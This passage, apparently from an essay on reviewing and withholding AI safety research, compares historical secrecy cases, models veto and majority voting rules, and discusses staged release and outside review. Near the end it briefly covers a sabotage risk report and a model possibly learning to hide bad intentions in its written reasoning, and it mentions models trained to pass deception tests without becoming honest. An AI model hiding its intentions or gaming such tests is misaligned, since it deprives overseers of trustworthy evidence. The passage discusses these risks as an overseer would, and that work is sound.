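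The bacterium also makes type B toxin, and in larger amounts, which may have misled the original team. When a mouse dies after an injection of both toxins, it is hard to tell which one killed it.

The correction left some questions open, and the danger was real, though smaller than the California team believed. *Immunological Characterization and Neutralizing Ability of Monoclonal Antibodies Directed Against Botulinum Neurotoxin* reports that existing antitoxins worked only when there was at least 1,190 times as much antitoxin as toxin, and concludes that doctors need stronger ones. Other tests succeeded at ratios between 20 and 200. Researchers who purified the toxin found it less potent in mice than a common form of type A but surprisingly active in nerve cells grown in a dish.

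Withholding the sequence hid part of the evidence that the toxin was less of a threat. Laboratories without it couldn't see the toxin's resemblance to type A, which would have led them to try the type A antitoxin. If a few laboratories with the right antitoxins had received the sequence and the strain at the start, they could have tested the claim without giving the public a recipe for the toxin.

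### GPT-2 in four sizes

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs. It published a paper about the model but released only the smallest of four versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report, lists the misuses the company feared, including fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media.

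OpenAI released larger versions in May and August while it and outside partners studied the model and looked for misuse. In August, it planned to release the largest version within a few months, but said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the latest version could change the plan. It released the largest version in November.

By then, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found people discussing the use of GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. The company acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat, and that determined people could build a similar model without its help. It also expected misuse to become more likely as such models became more reliable and coherent, so it didn't conclude from GPT-2 that language models in general were safe to release.

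The delay gave OpenAI nine months of observation, but no one has measured how much it hindered researchers who wanted the full model. It hindered outside work on one defence, software that detects machine-written text. OpenAI found that this software became more accurate when developers trained it on output from larger models, and outside developers couldn't generate that output without the full model.

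In MIT Technology Review, Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, applauded the intention behind OpenAI's gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said the company was deliberately creating an example for the field to learn from. The release had some influence as a precedent, and the Allen Institute staged the release of its own model, Grover.

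Staged release works only if the developer keeps control of the model between stages. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service and planned to release the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) later. Someone leaked the weights 12 days after the service opened.

### Which fears were wrong?

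The table compares what people feared with what they later learned.

| Case | Main fear | Later evidence | Length of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite | Germany builds a reactor or bomb | Germany abandoned graphite, but probably couldn't have made it pure enough | The rest of the war |
| Cryptography | Foreign codes become stronger and American codes weaker | The NSA objected to few papers, but any losses are secret | No overall figure |
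| H5N1 | Terrorism or an accidental release | The board changed its advice, and no misuse is publicly known | Five to six months |
| Botulinum | An attack that no antitoxin can treat | Existing antitoxin works, though tests disagree about the dose | About two years |
| GPT-2 | Fake news, impersonation and online abuse | OpenAI found little misuse during the staged release | Nine months |

The botulinum case is the only one in which outside tests directly contradicted the reason for withholding. The H5N1 board changed its mind after hearing from the authors and flu experts, not after any test of whether terrorists could use the papers. OpenAI and its partners looked for misuse of GPT-2 by watching what people did over a few months, which is weaker evidence than a laboratory test. Inman needed decades of hindsight. In the graphite case, nobody who was kept from the secret could have corrected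 a mistaken fear, and historians are still arguing about the case.

The botulinum researchers were easier to correct because their fear depended on one factual claim. Reviewers of AI safety papers sometimes make factual claims that an engineer could test, such as that a method will make training much cheaper. A worry that an idea will inspire someone to invent a better network is much harder to check.

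These five cases can't show how often reviewers are wrong. They are well known because they caused disputes or because the work later came out, and work that stayed secret may have left no public record. Withheld work that turned out to be harmless and trivial is also missing, since nobody had a reason to write about it.

### Why harmless releases prove little

When a released paper does no visible harm, that is only weak evidence that the risk was always small, though its reviewer may draw that conclusion. Suppose she thinks a paper is equally likely to have a 1% or a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If she releases it and nothing happens, the probability that the chance was 1% rises only from 50% to about 55%, because a paper with a 20% chance would usually cause no disaster either. Researchers learned much more from the antitoxin test, because it checked the reason for the fear and they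 didn't have to wait for an attack.

Precautions make a lack of known harm harder to interpret. During most of GPT-2's staged release, the public had only the weaker versions, so people who wanted to misuse the strongest one couldn't yet do so. Fouchier revised his paper before publication. These outcomes are partly evidence about the restricted versions, and they don't show what full and immediate publication would have done.

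In these cases, reviewers mainly feared weapons or misuse, whereas the concern with AI safety papers is that they might speed up AI development in general. An attack with a modified virus might be traceable to a paper. If an interpretability paper brings powerful AI forward by a week, observers can't distinguish it from a paper that had no effect. A long record of publications without visible harm is therefore even less reassuring about acceleration than about misuse.

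Some lessons that favor caution don't carry over easily either. A virus that spreads between people could kill millions, so a board might reasonably delay a paper even if the chance of misuse is very small. A reviewer who applies the same standard to a paper that might speed up AI progress by a few days needs an argument that those days are comparably dangerous.

The graphite case is the closest to a dispute about acceleration, because Szilard was worried about how soon Germany could build a reactor. But he wanted to keep only one figure from the scientists of one country during a war, and those scientists measured it themselves less than a year later. The secret lasted because they used impure graphite and misread the result. A safety group that withholds a useful training method needs every capable AI company to miss it for long enough to matter, and those companies have far better access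 to computing power than Bothe had to pure graphite.

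## How should a review be designed so that it withholds less useful work?

An organisation can greatly change how much harmless work its reviewers withhold, even if it can't make them much better at predicting acceleration. It can decide how likely harm must be before they withhold a paper, how many of them must object, and what happens to the paper afterwards.

### How likely must harm be?

Suppose withholding a paper would lose a benefit L, and publishing it has a probability p of causing a harm H. Publishing does pH of harm on average, so a reviewer should publish when pH is less than L. If the harm would be 20 times the benefit, she should publish if the chance of harm is below 5%.

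Suppose she estimates every probability at twice its true value. A paper with a true risk of 2.5% looks to her like 5%, so she withholds every paper with a true risk above 2.5%. If a paper's true risk is 3%, publishing it would do 0.6L of harm on average and L of good, so withholding it loses 0.4L.

If a reviewer withholds papers she rates above 5% risk but doubles every risk, the total loss depends on how many papers have a true risk between 2.5% and 5%. If nearly all safety papers carry a risk of about 1%, doubling it to 2% changes none of her decisions. But if she overestimates tenfold, her true cut-off falls to 0.5% and she withholds almost everything. Errors of several times are easy to imagine. For example, Thomas Kwa's guess at the probability that his team's ideas were useful for building AI fell from 45% to 15% after he left MIRI.

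Reviewers who write down p and H/L separately can also see where they disagree. If two reviewers both put the risk at 3%, but one thinks the harm would be 20 times the benefit and the other thinks 50 times, the first will approve publication and the second won't. An engineer's opinion of the paper won't settle that dispute. The drawback is that writing down numbers makes the estimates look more precise than they are, since both are rough guesses.

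### One objection or three?

Suppose five reviewers judge every paper independently, and each objects to 10% of harmless papers and 70% of harmful ones. These rates are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for AI safety reviewers.

Under a veto rule, one objection blocks a paper. If each of five reviewers independently accepts a harmless paper 90% of the time, all five accept it only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so the panel blocks 41% of harmless papers. It lets through only 0.2% of harmful papers, because all five reviewers would have to miss the danger. Under majority vote, three reviewers must object to block a paper. The panel then blocks only 0.9% of harmless papers but lets 16% of harmful ones through.

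The table applies these rates to 1,000 papers, 20 of them harmful, and adds a rule that requires two objections. The last column shows when each rule is the best of the three, depending on how many useful papers one would give up to prevent one harmful release.

| Objections needed to block | Harmless papers withheld (of 980) | Harmful papers released (of 20) | Best if a harmful release is as bad as losing |
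|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (veto) | 401 | 0.05 | More than 567 papers |
| 2 | 80 | 0.6 | 27 to 567 papers |
| 3 (majority) | 8 | 3.3 | Fewer than 27 papers |

Compared with majority vote, the veto rule blocks about 393 more harmless papers and about 3.2 more harmful ones. It is therefore better only if one harmful release is worse than losing about 120 harmless papers. Even then, an organisation would do better to require two objections, unless a harmful release is worse than losing 567.

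Paul Christiano guesses that a month of acceleration is ten times as bad as a month of faster safety research is good, which gives a rough idea of where real papers might fall. Suppose all progress in the safety field comes from 1,000 equally useful papers a year. A harmful paper that brings powerful AI forward by a week then does as much harm as ten weeks of safety research, or about 190 papers, does good. That favors the two-objection rule. If the paper brings powerful AI forward by a month, the harm is equivalent to losing about 830 papers, and the veto rule is best. So a veto can make sense for people who expect large accelerations, but an ordinary saving in training costs, which brings powerful AI forward by a few days, doesn't justify one.

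### The unilateralist's curse, in both directions

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why a group can make too many mistakes of one kind even when its members are unbiased and well-meaning. In the paper's model, any one of several people can take an action alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each person estimates the action's value with some random error. The more people there are, the more likely one of them is to overestimate the value enough to go ahead.

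Suppose an action's true value is −1, so it does harm, and the errors in people's estimates of that value follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each person has a 16% chance of thinking the action worthwhile. With five people, the chance that at least one of them acts is 58%.

Researchers often cite this "unilateralist's curse" as a reason not to publish when colleagues object. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the same problem occurs in reverse when any one person can *stop* an action, as each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can with a veto. When every reviewer has a veto, the most pessimistic one decides whether a paper passes, just as the most optimistic author decides whether a group of independent authors publishes. If a paper's true value is +1 and five reviewers each have a veto, the chance that at least one wrongly blocks it is again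 58%.

A majority vote avoids both problems, because the group in effect acts on its middle estimate. In the five-person model, voting does almost as well as a decision-maker who knows the true value. One person could instead decide for everyone, but then the group would have no protection against that person's errors.

A reviewer with a veto can partly correct the problem alone. Her veto matters only if nobody else objects, so she should ask what she would believe if she knew everyone else thought the paper was fine. In an example where people's errors are about as large as the real differences between actions, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that four people who can each act alone should act only if they estimate the action's value at more than 1, rather than more than 0. By symmetry, four reviewers with vetoes should object only if their estimate is below −1. *Rational unilateralists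 aren't so cursed* calls it a mistake to think the curse applies to all agents. But Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do the full calculation, so changing the voting rule is probably easier.

Vetoes look much better when many groups have the same result. Suppose three organisations independently discover the same result, and each holds its own five-person review. If all three use majority votes, there is a 41% chance that at least one releases a harmful result, compared with 0.7% if all three use vetoes. With vetoes, all three would block a harmless result only 7% of the time. But if three groups already have the result, others will probably find it soon, so releasing it does less harm. And when only one group has a result, as may often be true in a small field, no other organisation can release it after a mistaken veto.

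*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that loyalty, fear of punishment and conformity already stop most people from acting alone. On this view, a general principle of deferring to the group would slow progress further. Bostrom and colleagues concede that deference might not have been good for humanity in the past. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably wouldn't have. But they suggest that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures, and that modern scientists need less encouragement because their profession rewards originality.

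Both descriptions fit some people in AI safety. An academic gains a lot from publishing and may need a reason to listen to worried colleagues. An employee who would lose her job for leaking a secret, but would lose nothing for withholding harmless information, already has enough reason to stay silent.

### Whose objection counts?

One proposal in the alignment field would extend the veto beyond the review. Under it, researchers would withhold anything that would be dangerous if another researcher's view of AI were correct, even if they found that view absurd. The reasoning is that alignment researchers disagree deeply, and whoever is closest to the truth may be unable to convince the others. If everyone felt free to repeat what seemed harmless to them, either some dangerous ideas would get out or people would stop confiding in anyone who disagreed with them. Researchers could still share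 ideas they already knew or later worked out without help.

Suppose Alice tells Carol about her research, and Bob, who isn't involved, thinks it is dangerous. If Carol must defer to Bob, everyone in the field has a veto over everyone else's work. If 20 people have a veto and each independently objects to 10% of harmless papers, 88% of harmless papers would meet at least one objection.

When a critic raised this problem, the proposal's author confirmed a narrower reading, in which Carol must respect only Alice's view, because she learned of the idea from Alice. This is close to an ordinary promise of confidentiality. It could even reduce secrecy, because Alice can show her idea to a sceptic without worrying that he will publish it just to explain why it's wrong.

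The narrow promise can still last too long. A commenter suggested that if Carol would have had the same idea a week later, her promise should perhaps bind her for only a week. But she may not know when she would have had it, just as Kwa's team at MIRI could rarely tell which of its ideas had come from Nate Soares.

### Five reviewers who think alike

Majority vote works well in these examples because the reviewers make different mistakes. If all five always repeat the opinion of whoever speaks first, they do no better than one reviewer under any voting rule, blocking 10% of harmless papers and releasing 30% of harmful ones. If they do this half the time and judge independently the other half, a majority vote blocks 5.4% of harmless papers instead of 0.9%, and releases 23% of harmful ones instead of 16%.

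Bostrom and colleagues likewise argue that voting reduces bias only if people's biases are at least partly independent. Reviewers at one organisation have often read the same essays, worked for the same few employers and heard the same stories about papers that did harm. Five of them may therefore make much more similar errors than five independent reviewers would.

Inviting outsiders to review an organisation's papers helps only if their errors differ from the insiders'. Suppose three insiders wrongly believe that any paper about how networks learn is dangerous. Two outsiders who learned the subject from the same people will probably agree with them. If the outsiders have other backgrounds, they may disagree, but they will still lose the vote three to two unless they are given enough votes to change the result or the insiders are willing to change their minds.

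Under a veto rule, extra reviewers can't get a harmless paper released once someone has blocked it. If two equally accurate outsiders join the five reviewers in the earlier example, the share of harmless papers blocked rises from 41% to 52%. Conjecture's policy has a similar weakness. The company consults outsiders about making a project public only after the whole team has agreed, so outsiders can stop a release but can't overturn one insider's objection. To withhold useful work less often, an organisation should ask outsiders about the papers its own staff want to keep secret.

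A review should also collect reviewers' opinions before any discussion. A commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* described a method used by Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting. He becomes even more confident in an answer when forecasters whose views don't usually go together agree on it. The commenter feared that pressure to conform would destroy the variety of opinion that makes such agreement informative, and suggested that people form their views separately but still act together. A release review can do this with little effort by having each reviewer write down a probability before the meeting.

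### What it costs to ask

Outside consultation takes time from people who have little to spare. If five people each spent three hours on a paper, reviewing 1,000 papers would take 15,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. Beren Millidge expects that requests would overwhelm any small group of trusted insiders. He also doubts that the people the field trusts today will have most of the ideas it needs, so they may not be the best judges of what others could do with a paper.

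Under majority vote, the organisation can avoid some of this work by stopping as soon as three reviewers agree. In the five-person example, that cuts readings by a third without changing any decision. The organisation could also have one person read every paper and consult the other four only when she objects, with three objections still needed to block a paper. This would reduce the readings from 5,000 to about 1,450, but about seven of the 20 harmful papers would get through instead of three.

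Having to consult someone also discourages people from publishing. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) advises researchers who are unsure about a paper to ask someone more senior. In the discussion of *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research*, the post's author suggested that an assessment taking only minutes could show whether to consult someone more experienced. Neel Nanda answered that having to ask can make newcomers anxious, and that he would publish fewer blog posts himself if he felt he had to check each one with someone like Chris Olah. For a beginner, approaching a well-known stranger with work that might be worthless may be a bigger obstacle than the time it takes.

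Suppose 100 beginners each have a paper with a 0.1% chance of doing harm, and the harm would be 20 times the benefit of one paper. Publishing all 100 would do as much harm, on average, as losing two papers. If requiring the beginners to ask permission first led 20 of them to give up, the lost benefit would be at least ten times the average harm prevented.

Hobbhahn and Chan largely avoid this problem by telling people not to worry much about a first project done without a mentor, and to seek advice only if they are convinced there is cause for concern. An organisation could similarly exempt first projects from review and name someone to answer questions within a few days. The risk is that a beginner occasionally finds something important, but such a person has probably already had enough praise from experienced researchers to know whom to ask.

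### Wider circles and expiry dates

Hobbhahn and Chan recommend graded release for work that could substantially advance AI capabilities. Researchers would first share this work with a few trusted people and organisations, but would publish less risky work widely from the start.

They also suggest sorting papers by risk. Fundamental insights into how networks work carry the most risk, because they can lead to new designs or training methods. Tools for detecting something inside a network are usually safer, and a paper that adds one more example of a known finding is safer still. This sorting reduces over-restriction because most papers need only a brief look. It works less well for a modest-looking paper with an unexpected use.

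Hobbhahn and Chan argue for starting small because most of the direct benefit to alignment, in their view, comes from a fairly small community working on similar problems. If so, an early private release preserves much of the benefit. Gross's study of wartime patents offers some support, since he found no loss of follow-up work for contractors who could show their secret inventions to people who needed them. But Hobbhahn and Chan acknowledge that the private circle usually leaves out newcomers. *Consider keeping your threat models private* raises a similar concern about ideas for how AI might cause harm. If people discussed these only in private, researchers outside the main organisations would find it harder to work on the dangers that leading groups take most seriously, and people could no longer pool their knowledge in public forums.

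Private circles can also leak. If 20 people receive a draft and each has a 2% chance of passing it on, the chance that someone does is 33%. In the discussion of *Publishing alignment research and infohazards*, one participant doubted that any practical website, security procedure or vetting could keep out a determined government. If so, the secret would reach the most capable and dangerous outsiders while staying hidden from ordinary researchers. This objection is serious if the organisation fears a hostile state, but less so if it only wants to avoid giving busy engineers an idea they wouldn't otherwise notice.

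Authors may not control the later stages either. Hobbhahn and Chan mention Nanda's work on grokking, in which a network suddenly learns a general rule long after it has memorised its training examples. The work spread widely among academics after his Twitter thread about it went viral. A researcher who posts something on a specialist forum should therefore be willing for the whole field to read it.

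Graded release helps only if someone eventually shares the paper more widely. An expiry date on the restriction makes this more likely, because the paper comes out then unless reviewers decide again to withhold it. Without one, people who want to publish have to reopen the case, which is easy to put off.

A second review can also correct mistakes. In the veto example, five reviewers withhold 401 harmless papers. If five new reviewers judge those papers independently a year later, each with a veto, they release 237 of them. They also judge the 20 harmful papers that the first group stopped, with about a 5% chance of releasing any. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because a harmless paper that worried one group is more likely than average to worry another. If the same people vote again without new information, they may renew every restriction.

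The expiry date on a restriction should depend on the reason for secrecy. If reviewers think another group will find the result in six months, keeping it secret for two years achieves nothing after the first six months. If they are waiting for a safeguard, they need to check that it exists before the paper comes out. Expiry dates create work, and an organisation that misses one could release something dangerous through neglect. Sending a reminder a month before each date can reduce that risk, but someone still has to read the paper again.

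### Millidge's conditions for secrecy

Millidge would put the burden of proof on whoever wants secrecy. He thinks people should call an idea an infohazard only if they have strong experimental evidence that it meets four conditions:

1. It advances capabilities substantially, by more than the median paper at the NeurIPS conference.
2. It works on real machine learning systems at scale.
3. The machine learning community doesn't already know about it.
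4. There is no reason to expect it to help safety more than capabilities, because it is purely a capabilities idea.

These conditions would prevent the mistake Millidge most often describes, in which someone keeps an untested idea secret and goes on believing that it is powerful. But they would probably also abolish most release reviews for safety research, because a real safety paper has some use for safety and so doesn't meet the fourth condition, however much it speeds up AI. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the case that worries critics most, wouldn't have met it either. Millidge says his rules allow for exceptional circumstances, but a reviewer still needs a way to recognise them.

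The second condition is also hard to meet safely. A small organisation may not be able to afford an experiment at scale, and an improvement can help a large model much more than a small one, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer. To prove that an idea is dangerous, the organisation might have to do the capabilities research it wants to avoid. The first condition is fairly weak, since half the papers at NeurIPS are better than the median.

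The first three conditions are good questions but poor requirements. An engineer can check whether an idea is already known and whether it works on a small model. The reviewer can then use the answers to estimate p and weigh the danger against the benefit to safety, instead of applying the fourth condition.

A literature search alone could help a lot. Suppose a reviewer plans to withhold a paper because she puts its risk at 10%, above her 5% cut-off. She also thinks there is a 50% chance that engineers already know the idea, which would make publishing it harmless. If the search finds the idea in earlier papers, she can publish and gain the full benefit L. If it doesn't, her risk estimate rises to 20% and she still withholds the paper. On average, she gains half of L for a few days' work. However, she might mistake an obscure idea for a widely used one, and Tamsin Leake worries that a new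 paper could draw engineers' attention to something they had ignored.

Reviewers could ask these questions when a project begins. Nanda and Stephen Casper both think that if a result would be too dangerous to publish, the researcher should often have worked on something else. An early decision can spare a researcher a year of work that nobody outside will see. But at that stage the reviewer has only an untested idea to judge, so she is more likely to overestimate it. A good compromise might be to reject only projects that would be dangerous if they succeeded and of little use if kept private, and to judge the rest by their results.

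### Publishing the finding without the recipe

Authors can sometimes publish what they found without explaining how to reproduce it. For example, a team could report that a popular safety method fails on certain requests without listing the requests. Hobbhahn and Chan give another reason to withhold part of a test for deception. If developers have every question, they may train their models to pass the test without making them honest. Researchers who keep some questions private can still check whether a model has learned more than the published answers.

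This works badly when the finding is the useful part. An engineer who reads that a third of a network does almost nothing needs little more help. Competitors can learn that a cheaper training method is worth looking for just from a claim that one exists. Determined people can also work out missing details. Bostrom and colleagues recount how staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together and published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, which only four governments are thought to have known.

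Withholding part of a paper also prevents outsiders from checking it properly, as happened with the botulinum toxin. Authors can reduce this problem by giving the missing part to a few people who can test the claim.

### Letting an outsider see what was removed

Anthropic has tried a related arrangement with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report assessed the risk that the company's models might, acting on their own, contribute to a later catastrophe, and judged it very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic removed some passages from the public version and asked METR to comment publicly on the removals.

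According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR's staff saw Anthropic's report with and without the redactions. They considered what kind of information Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it had fairly weighed the public's interest in transparency, and whether the missing information affected any of METR's disagreements with the report.

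Anthropic's redactions were fairly small and covered how it filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ across generations, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic said it made them to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information. METR agreed that these reasons fit the redacted passages and thought that publishing them would do little for transparency or safety, or would even do harm. METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction in the public text.

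METR asked for one change to the public version, a summary of the redacted information that explained how Anthropic had ruled out dramatic differences in capability between its models. METR considered this information important to its own conclusions, and Anthropic added the summary. Readers then knew what kind of evidence METR had relied on, though they still couldn't see the figures.

The wider review exposed a more important problem. Anthropic first told METR that it had put negligible training pressure on its models' written reasoning. Such pressure could teach a model to hide bad intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. So an outside reader with access to confidential material can improve the work as well as judge the redactions.

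This process took about ten weeks for one report, from 20 August to 28 October. METR signed a nondisclosure agreement and had to let Anthropic review its text for confidential information before publication, though Anthropic made no changes. METR couldn't verify some of the company's figures and managed to interview only one employee about Anthropic's answers. It also accepted commercial advantage as a legitimate reason for redaction, so its approval of the redactions doesn't mean that publishing the redacted passages would have sped up AI.

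Outside checks continued in 2026. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 and again covered the redactions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a version of another Anthropic report that included five passages the public can't see.

A pilot arrangement with several companies gave METR less power. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of its nonpublic information. Companies could also remove such information, and METR mentioned a removal only if it thought it was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR says the pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability.

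In each of these cases, the outsider checked gaps in a report that the public could read. Papers that an organisation withholds completely need a different check. The organisation could give a trusted outsider a list of everything it withheld during the year, let her read 20 papers chosen at random, and allow her to publish how many she thought it should have released. Donors and job applicants would then have some evidence about the secret work. Reading 20 papers should take far less than ten weeks. However, the outsider could also leak what she reads, and the organisation would have to let her publish the number even if it was embarrassing.

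### Scoring reviewers' predictions

Reviewers can't learn from their mistakes unless someone records what they expected. METR advised Anthropic to make more predictions about its models' performance in advance, so that staff could see how accurate their expectations were and notice surprises. Release reviewers could make similar predictions about publications.

Before a paper comes out, each reviewer would write down the probability of an outcome that people can check later, such as whether a paper on training methods will cite it within a year. Suppose a reviewer gives this a 20% chance for each of 50 papers, and it happens for two of them. Her estimates implied ten, so they were five times too high. She and her colleagues can take that into account in later reviews.

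Serious harm is too rare for reviewers' predictions of it to be scored directly. A reviewer who thinks 5% of papers will do harm, when the true figure is 2.5%, expects five harmful papers in every 100 instead of two or three. Chance could easily produce a gap that small. It is better to score predictions of more common events that must happen before a paper can do harm, such as whether other engineers reproduce a claimed saving, or whether the saving shrinks when they combine it with existing methods. This scoring will still miss companies that use an idea without saying so.

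Withheld papers are harder to score because nobody outside has been able to use them. Reviewers can learn something when another group publishes the same result or when a restriction expires. They could also release a few randomly chosen papers whose estimated risk is just above the cut-off. If the harm would be 20 times the benefit and the risk is 6%, each release loses a fifth of a paper's benefit on average, so ten releases would lose the benefit of two papers. Ten releases are too few to show whether the risk is really 6%, but they would show whether engineers are interested in the kind of work reviewers withhold.
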